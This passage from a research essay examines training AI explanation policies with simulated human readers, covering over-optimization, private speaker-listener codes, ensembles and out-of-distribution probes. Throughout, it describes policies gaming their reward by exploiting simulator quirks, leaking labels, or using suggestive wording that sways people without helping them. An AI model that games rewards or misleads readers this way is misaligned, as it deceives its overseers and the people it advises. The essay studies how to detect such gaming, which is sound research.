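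A pool that judges the same policy's explanations for months would have much more opportunity to learn a private code. Comparing newcomers' first few decisions with regulars' decisions on the same items would show how much of the score depends on familiarity. Lazaridou and colleagues' mixing would also make a private code harder to learn, but it would hide any benefit people get from becoming used to a good explainer's vocabulary.

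### One explanation, different readers

A simulated recipient can also mislead training because it reads explanations differently from people. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that the same trained explanations of surprising AI behavior helped some language models and hurt others. In one example of such behavior, a model was asked about a function called with 10 and 2. It usually claimed that the results ranged from 2 to 9, when they ranged from 2 to 11. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" almost eliminated the error.

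The researchers collected thousands of such cases and trained two Qwen models to explain their own behavior. The training examples were written reports of experimental results, so no simulated reader supplied a reward. Five other models, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether particular changes to a prompt would change the Qwen models' behavior. Each did this with and without the explanations.

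Explanations from the untrained Qwen models did not change readers' accuracy. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest readers and hurt the strongest. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong. The strongest readers could already predict a lot from the original conversation, so believing a wrong explanation could lower their accuracy more. A reward based on a weak reader's accuracy would have favored the trained explanations, while one based on a strong reader's accuracy would have penalized them.

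Readers of similar ability can also differ. In a separate test, three leading models could consult machine-written descriptions of another model's internal activity before making such predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.79 to 0.65 with the descriptions, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost less than 0.01. The models chose which descriptions to request, so they didn't all read the same text.

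None of the tests involved human readers, so nobody knows which of these readers most resembles a person. Predicting an AI's behavior is also a different task from judging who wrote a post. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an explanation that helps one reader will help another, or that a more capable simulator is safer.

### Simulators that ignore the explanation

Some simulated readers barely use explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how a text classifier would label new texts. The models sometimes saw examples of the classifier's labels and explanations of how it worked. Half of the test texts were ones the classifier got wrong, so a model that always gave the true label would match it only 50% of the time.

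Given only a description of the task and the names of the labels, models still matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets, because they solved the task themselves and made some of the same mistakes. Explanations improved the match only slightly. For short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated dentists with "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as signs against the label. The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

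Poché and colleagues also replaced the label names with "Class_1", "Class_2" and so on, to make the models rely on the explanations. But the highest scores then went to explanations that revealed which label each code stood for and contained no information about how the classifier worked. This is the label leakage discussed earlier, in a setting meant to prevent a different shortcut.

HD-RL's simulated recipient does use the explanations, since almost all of its advantage over simple guessing came from them. A language model merely prompted to imitate a person is more likely to ignore them. When Shu and colleagues prompted Qwen this way, it was far more accurate than the volunteers, probably because it relied on its own ability to recognize AI writing.

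A reward based on such a reader contains little information about explanations. Suppose the model is 90% sure of the right answer with one explanation and 91% sure with another. HD-RL's logarithmic reward differs by only 0.011 between them, and its length penalty cancels that difference if the better explanation is 11 tokens longer. The algorithm also divides differences in reward by their spread, so a tiny spread magnifies differences that may come only from length or random error.

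### Resets and ensembles

Resets keep a learning listener from developing a private code with the speaker. They would do less for a frozen simulated recipient like HD-RL's, which doesn't learn alongside the speaker. A developer could refit it from random weights on the same decisions, but the new version would still learn how the same people responded to the same explanations. Limiting how closely it fits those decisions takes less work and may help just as much. Shu and colleagues already used dropout when they fitted theirs.

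An *ensemble* combines the predictions of several models, in the hope that their errors will partly cancel out. Lambert lists ensembles of reward models among the remedies for over-optimization, citing work by Coste and colleagues. How much an ensemble helps depends on how similar the errors are. If $k$ models have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of their average error is

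$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

With $\sigma=5$ points, five models reduce the error to 3.0 points if the correlation is 0.2, but only to 4.6 if it is 0.8. In the second case, even an unlimited number of models would leave an error of 4.5 points.

The five networks in HD-RL's simulated recipient probably make similar errors. They started from different random weights and processed the data in different orders, but all five learned from the same decisions and take the same numbers from Qwen's internal state as input. If those numbers don't distinguish two wordings that people read differently, none of the networks can learn the difference. The explanation policy also started as a copy of Qwen, so the model writing the explanations and the one reading them may have missed the same distinctions.

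The way the developer combines the predictions can also change which explanation scores higher. Suppose five networks predict accuracies of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 for an unusual explanation, and 0.70 each for an ordinary one. The unusual explanation has the higher average, at 0.73 against 0.70, but the ordinary one scores higher if the developer uses the lowest prediction, at 0.70 against 0.50. Using the lowest prediction is safer when disagreement between the networks indicates that an explanation is unlike the training data, though it also penalizes good explanations that are new. Neither rule helps if all five networks wrongly predict 0.90.

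### Mixing simulators and holding one out

Simulators built on different language models, or fitted to decisions by different groups of people, should have less similar errors, but models from different sources can still make similar predictions. In the experiments by Poché and colleagues, three models from different companies made the same prediction about 85% of the time, while a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the pattern of small gains from explanations. Adding Llama would make the mixture more varied, but it agreed with the classifier less often, so some of the variety might just be poor prediction. A developer has to check each simulator against human decisions before using it in the reward.

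Averaging over a mixture of simulators does not remove every private code. If a phrase raises one simulator's predicted accuracy by 20 points and lowers that of three others by 2 points each, the average still rises by 3.5 points, so training will favor the phrase. Rewarding the smallest improvement across the simulators would discourage it, but would also reject an explanation that helped three simulators and slightly hurt an unrepresentative fourth. That could happen often if weak and strong readers differ as much as they did in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment.

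The choice of rule can have large effects. *Know your audience* (Singh, Saxe and colleagues, 2022) trained a speaker to describe pictures to two frozen listeners, one of which saw them only in grayscale. The speaker earned a reward when the listener that saw color picked the right picture and the grayscale listener did not. One caption shrank from "the yellow jacket with a black hood" to "yellow". On everyday photographs, both listeners became much less accurate during training, but the speaker earned more because the difference between them had grown. This would be a poor way to reward explanations, but the experiment shows how precisely a speaker can fit its listeners' peculiarities without being told what they are.

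It may be better to keep an extra simulator out of training. Lazaridou and colleagues' fixed listener was most useful before it was used as a reward. Suppose a policy's explanations raise predicted accuracy by 12 points with the training simulators but by only 4 points with the held-out one. Much of the 12-point gain is then probably specific to the training simulators, and the developer can stop before paying for a human test. The held-out simulator becomes less independent each time the developer uses it to choose a policy, as a set of test items does.

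### Refitting on fresh human decisions

Collecting new decisions from people addresses the change in the explanations more directly. The developer trains the policy for a while, shows its new explanations to people, refits the simulated recipient on their decisions and resumes training. The simulated recipient has then been fitted to the kind of explanation it has to score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates how much this could help. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a newly fitted reward model for each, the formula has an extra term of $\beta d\log k$. In the earlier example, with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.4$ and $d=4.5$, two stages would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0, and four would raise it to 4.3. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount to the gain but also doubles the amount of human data required. At the pace of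 HD-RL's volunteers, four collections of the original size would take 16 months.

These figures are optimistic. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage and that the distances add. The researchers did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short. It also leaves the loss from random error unchanged.

A cheaper plan would be to collect the same 21,263 decisions in four batches of about 5,300, and refit the simulated recipient after each batch on all the decisions collected so far. The first version would be less accurate because it had less data, but later versions would learn from explanations close to the ones they had to score. New people should make at least some of the later decisions, or the simulated recipient may learn how returning participants read the policy's code.

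### Errors that every simulator shares

Several simulators can make the same wrong predictions about people. If they were all trained on decisions by volunteers who had plenty of time, none of them can predict what a moderator with two hundred posts left to judge will do. Language models also share information that many people lack, so an explanation that mentions an obscure grammatical feature might help every simulator in a mixture and mean nothing to most readers. New human decisions can correct these errors only if they come from the readers and conditions missing from the training data.

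Perfect prediction would not fix the reward itself either. The 2022 experiments used the gold model's scores as the truth, so they left out any difference between the answers people choose and the answers they really want. Similarly, an explanation can lead someone to a correct decision that is not well-founded. If people follow suggestive wording, an accurate simulated recipient will predict that they do, and the policy will get more reward by using such wording. Improving the simulated recipient could strengthen this effect, because the policy would get a clearer signal about which words sway people.

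## Probing outside the training distribution

A score may rise during training because the explanations improved, or the gain may depend on the particular items, people or mix of cases. A developer can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time and measuring the gain again. An *out-of-distribution probe* is a test on cases that differ from the training cases in a chosen way.

None of the new experiments below trained explanations on human decisions. One rewarded text that helped a simulated reader answer factual questions, so it concerned judgments about the world. In the others, readers predicted what an AI system would do, which is a different skill because it includes predicting the system's mistakes.

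### Crossing items with people

Suppose a developer trains a policy to explain who wrote a post, using a fixed set of posts and a fixed group of people, and then compares its explanations with the untrained policy's. The gains below are invented differences in recipients' accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Original people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Training posts | +12 | +8 |
| New posts, same source | +9 | +6 |
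| Shifted posts | not tested | +1 |

The shifted posts come from another AI writer, and only a fifth of them are AI-written instead of half.

The gain is 12 points when the original people judge the training posts, but only six when new people judge new posts from the same source. The original people gain nine points on new posts, so three of the 12 depend on the original people. New people gain eight points on the training posts, so another two depend on those posts. The last point appears only when the original people judge the training posts. A developer who changed only the posts or only the people would overstate the gain, reporting nine or eight points instead of six.

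The grid can show what a gain depends on, but not why. The three points tied to the original people could come from a private vocabulary they have learned, or from their reading more carefully than the newcomers. The six points that survive could come from a shortcut rule that holds for every post from that source, or from habits that everyone on the recruitment site shares. HD-RL's human results belong in the cell with new posts and (probably mostly) new people, so they leave the same possibilities open.

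The +1 is also ambiguous because both the writer and the mix changed, and the policy may be worse at recognizing the new writer. Suppose its hints only pass on its guess, and people who would otherwise be right half the time lean towards that guess to a fixed degree. Their gain is then proportional to how far the policy's own accuracy exceeds 50%. If that accuracy falls from 86% to 56%, a gain of six points shrinks to one, even if people respond to the hints as before. The developer should therefore record the policy's accuracy in every row.

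Filling in the grid would take 20,000 decisions if each of the five conditions had 400 posts and 100 people who judged 40 posts each. That is nearly as many decisions as HD-RL's volunteers made in four months. Even then, with the variances assumed earlier, the difference between two neighboring cells would have a standard error of about two points. The drops from 12 to 6 and from 6 to 1 would be distinguishable from chance, but the smaller ones might not be. With less data, it makes sense to test new people on new posts first, and to fill in the other cells only if the gain is much smaller than in training.

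### Cases from another source

Using a new source of cases changes many regularities at once, including ones the developer hasn't noticed, whereas cue-reversed items change only the one they target. A gain that persists on the new cases doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the old source. If the gain disappears, the developer still has to find out which regularity it depended on.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) ran several tests of this kind in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open language model, to write paragraphs that convey how likely their claims are to be true. For each trivia question, the model wrote a paragraph on the topic, and a simulated reader then assigned probabilities to the possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, similar to the reward in HD-RL. The trained model would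 write, for instance, that a book was 75% likely to be *Treasure Island*.

The table compares the model before and after this reward training. The model had already learned to express confidence by imitating examples before the training began. Accuracy is how often the reader's top answer was right or, for biographies, the share of claims that were true. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect.

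| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 61.0% → 64.7% | 0.166 → 0.108 |
| *Jeopardy!* questions | 62.5% → 65.7% | 0.162 → 0.088 |
| Science exams | 54.9% → 56.9% | 0.313 → 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.5% → 38.9% | 0.389 → 0.342 |
| Biographies | 44.5% → 46.8% | 0.301 → 0.266 |

Calibration improved on every test, but confidence was much less reliable on biomedical questions, where calibration error was three times as high as on trivia. The gain in accuracy also shrank, from 3.8 points on trivia to 0.4 on biomedical questions, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

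Band and colleagues emphasize the larger contrast between their model and one trained only to be factually correct, which had a calibration error of 0.367 on trivia. But that model rarely expressed doubt, and the evaluation assigned the reader 100% confidence in it. Comparing results before and after training better measures the reward's effect.

These five tests changed the subject but kept the language model Claude 2 as the reader. Claude 2 had also produced the forecasts that the training reader learned to imitate and helped choose the final version from five candidates. People took part only in a trivia test, where accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.1% (possibly by chance) and calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.116.

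Those people were also carefully selected. The researchers screened 117 workers, kept 15, and later dropped five whose answers no longer agreed well with Claude's. The workers saw the correct answer, then reported whether the paragraph's top answer matched it and how confident the paragraph made them. The results show that people selected this way can read the paragraphs much as Claude does, but not that people would answer science or medical questions better.

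### Thirty-five points with hints and two without

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained language models to write reasoning from which another model could predict their behavior. In one setting, the researchers added a hint to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, and the predicting model had to say what the trained model would answer if the hint were removed. In the other, it predicted the trained model's answers to related questions with no planted hints. Training improved these predictions by about 35 points in the first setting and about 2 in the second.

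Karvonen and colleagues cite these two figures as evidence that strong results with planted hints may overstate how well a method works in general. The figures are correct, but Hase and Potts trained a separate policy for each setting, so the difference between 35 points and 2 doesn't measure how well one policy transfers to new cases.

The two scores also measure different things. The 35 points are on a score that combines how often the reader detects a hint's influence with how often it avoids false alarms, while the 2 points are plain accuracy. The researchers also picked general questions on which the reader and the model disagreed about the right answer, which makes prediction harder. Their remark, in the discussion of limitations, that they saw no transfer between the two settings is more relevant, though they give no figures for it.

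Their probes within the hint setting are more informative. They trained the models on six hints and kept six others for testing. The largest model's score on the unseen hints rose from 35% to 70%. A smaller model trained on one collection of exam questions gained 28 to 47 points on three others.

The method still worked with new wording and new subjects, but it helped much less with hints *against* an answer, such as a fake code comment marking a choice as incorrect. Training raised the score on these hints only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an answer.

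Two ways of training with the same reward also performed differently on the unseen hints. Reinforcement learning alone leveled off at around 67%. The other method, in which the model rewrote reasoning that had misled the reader and then learned from the rewritten version, reached 81%.

More varied training may help gains carry over. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behavior, using thousands of varied cases drawn mostly from real conversations. The models improved on prompts from a new source and on planted hints, which were not in their training. But they gave only yes-or-no predictions, and nobody had to understand an explanation.

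### A less accurate AI

In this probe, the decision stays the same but the AI gives wrong advice more often. The developer can collect cases that the AI gets wrong, or instruct it to argue for the wrong answer on some cases. The AI's own mistakes often occur on deceptive cases that people would also get wrong alone, so a group without AI help should judge the same cases. Instructed mistakes can fall on easy cases, where people notice them more easily than in real use.

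The explanations pass if people who receive wrong advice are at least as accurate as people without help. HD-RL's hints might well fail. If people follow the wording 69% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, they will be right on only 31% of the posts where the wording points to the wrong answer. Hints that only directed attention to useful features would reduce accuracy less.

A pass can also come from people distrusting everything the AI says, so the developer has to check that they still accept right advice.

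### Taking the explanation away

A withdrawal test, like the one suggested earlier for HD-RL, measures whether people have learned anything they can use alone. One group practices with explanations and another with only the correct answers, and both then judge new cases without help.

Suppose one group practices with explanations and scores 64%, while another practices with feedback alone and scores 56%. On new posts without help, the first group scores 57% and the second 60%. In that case, the explanations helped while they were available, but people learned less than they would have from feedback alone. Perhaps they followed the explanations instead of looking for patterns themselves.

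A delayed test repeats this days or weeks later, with new cases each time. If the gain lasts, people have remembered something. If it fades, they may have forgotten a useful method, or may have noticed a feature only because they had just read about it.

Participants who don't return can distort the result. If a third of the participants score 50%, a third 60% and a third 70%, the average is 60%. If the lowest-scoring third drops out, the average rises to 65% although nobody has improved. The developer should compare returning participants' scores with their own earlier scores, and test the control group after the same delay.

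Shu and colleagues did not run either test on HD-RL's explanations, so the slow improvement described earlier remains the only evidence about lasting skill.

### The bare verdict in place of the explanation

Another group sees only the AI's answer. If people do just as well with the answer alone, the explanation adds nothing to their accuracy. The LSAT explanations mentioned at the start passed this test easily.

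HD-RL's hints don't state a verdict, but the developer can have another model name the likely author from the hints alone, then show people that answer. A more demanding comparison would show people the best verdict available. When trained on its own verdicts, Qwen was about as accurate as the classifier in the hotel-review experiment. If people responded to Qwen's verdicts as they did to the classifier's when these came with a note on its accuracy, they would score about 75%, well above their score with HD-RL's hints. The tasks differ, so this estimate is only a reason to run the test.

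Equal accuracy doesn't prove that an explanation works by passing on the AI's verdict, so the developer should also check which posts people get wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong about 20 posts out of 100. If both groups do badly on those 20, the explanations are probably passing on the verdict. If the people with explanations get many of the 20 right but make more mistakes on the other 80, they are using the explanations in some other way.

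Hase and Potts included a similar control, a reader that saw the model's answer but not its reasoning. With planted hints, training raised the score of the reader that saw the reasoning by 31 to 48 points and left the control's score almost unchanged, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

Without the control, the results on the general questions would all have looked like better explaining. For questions on everyday ethics and law, training raised prediction accuracy because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning had become more useful. For the other two sets of questions, the advantage of seeing the reasoning did grow, from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and from 1.5 to 3 on the other.

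The test makes no sense if people have to predict the AI's answer to the same case it has just judged, because everyone could score 100% by repeating the verdict.

### From model readers to people

Giving explanations to a different kind of reader can test them as severely as using them on a different kind of case. Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, trained one model to describe photographs of birds and another to guess, from the description alone, which of 200 species an image classifier had named. Each description consisted of six claims, such as "yellow belly". The guesses were right 13% of the time when training rewarded only accurate descriptions, and 53% of the time when it also rewarded descriptions that helped the guesser.

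The researchers then tested the descriptions on 40 people, who chose among five species after a short introduction to them. Descriptions tuned to help the model reader also made people more accurate overall than untuned ones did. There were two tuned versions, one that could mention any feature and one that had learned to concentrate on the head, colors and patterns. The model reader's results poorly predicted which of the two would help people more.

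| Species | Any feature: model | Any feature: people | Limited features: model | Limited features: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 100% | 52% | 96% | 79% |
| Wilson's warbler | 83% | 60% | 96% | 36% |
| Black-and-white warbler | 100% | 71% | 87% | 94% |

For all three species, the version that worked better for the model worked worse for people. The goldfinch and Wilson's warbler are both yellow. The first version described the goldfinch's yellow belly and short bill, which fit either bird, while the second mentioned its black wings and forehead. On Wilson's warbler, people scored lower with the second version than with the untuned descriptions (44%).

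Each human figure comes from only about 32 answers, and these are the three species that Teneggi and colleagues discuss in detail. The model figures come from two different readers, each trained with its own describer. Still, the researchers picked species on which the model readers did well and gave people only five options instead of 200. Both choices should have made it easier for people to match the model's scores.

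Untrained explanations can produce the same kind of gap. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanations of its earlier answers and 63.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Models used as readers gained about 15 to 31 points on average, but they could decline to predict, so some of the gain may come from answering more often.

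The wording of the follow-up questions mattered too. People gained six points from the explanations when a question included extra background facts, but lost two when GPT-3.5 had written the question. A developer who used only one kind of question could therefore have concluded that the explanations helped or that they did harm, depending on the kind. Hong and Roth conclude that an experiment partly measures the design of its test questions.

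### How probes wear out

A probe stays informative only if nobody uses it to choose between policies. If a developer picks the policy with the best score on posts by a second AI writer, selection inflates that score as it would any other.

A very large probe would make the inflation negligible, but using it to improve the policy would still make it less informative. If the developer adjusts the policy until its hints work for the second writer, the improvement for that writer is real. But the probe no longer shows how the policy will do with a new writer, because the policy has now been tuned to the second one. Reading through the failures and rewriting the policy's instructions has the same effect, even if nobody looks at the score.

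Repeated attempts are also a problem when the probe gives only a pass or a fail. If a poor policy has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the developer retrains after each failure, there is a 52% chance that at least one of seven equally poor versions passes.

The best protection is to divide the probes into two groups before training. The developer can use the *working probes* as often as necessary to find faults, but should treat them as part of the training conditions. The developer keeps the other probes sealed until the policy is final. These should involve different kinds of change from the working probes, because new posts by the second writer would not be a new condition for a policy already adjusted to that writer. If the working probes use another writer and a less accurate AI, the sealed ones might use longer posts and a withdrawal test.

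Someone outside the training team should choose the sealed probes and keep their content secret. The comparison group and the gain that counts as a pass should be in writing before anyone sees a result. After a failure, the opened probe becomes a working probe, and the next version needs a different sealed one. A developer who plans six releases and wants to open two probes for each therefore needs at least 12 sealed probes.

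People need to be held out for testing, just as cases do. Band and colleagues chose their final version using only trivia questions, so the science and biomedical questions played no part in the choice. But they used the same Claude reader for both the choice and the later tests, so the tests could not show how far the model had adapted to that reader.

### Changes that nobody thought to test

No finite set of probes can cover everything a policy will meet in use. For example, Hase and Potts's method did well on unseen hints and on other collections of questions, but it didn't work for hints against an answer. Someone who hadn't tested those hints might have concluded that the method worked for planted hints in general.

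If a developer drew ten probes at random from all the changes a policy will face, and the policy passed every one, it could still fail on up to 26% of such changes (at 95% confidence). Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 probes without a failure. In practice, developers can only test the changes they think of, so they can't draw probes at random.

A single failed probe is enough to refute the claim that the explanations help everywhere, and it can reveal the problem before the explanations are put to use. A pass is more informative when the probe targets a known way of gaming the reward. For example, a policy's explanations might help people more than the bare verdict does, and also help people from another source and with another AI writer. The policy could still fail for some new reason, but these results would rule out several of the most likely causes of a false gain.

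The developer has to keep measuring after release to address the remaining risk. One method is to withhold the explanation in a small random share of cases. If people make 20,000 decisions and 5% of them come without an explanation, the 1,000 unaided decisions give a standard error of about 1.5 points (more if a few people make most of them). That is precise enough to detect a drop in the gain from six points to one. But somebody has to find out the correct answers, which isn't always possible. A moderator, for example, may never learn who wrote a post.
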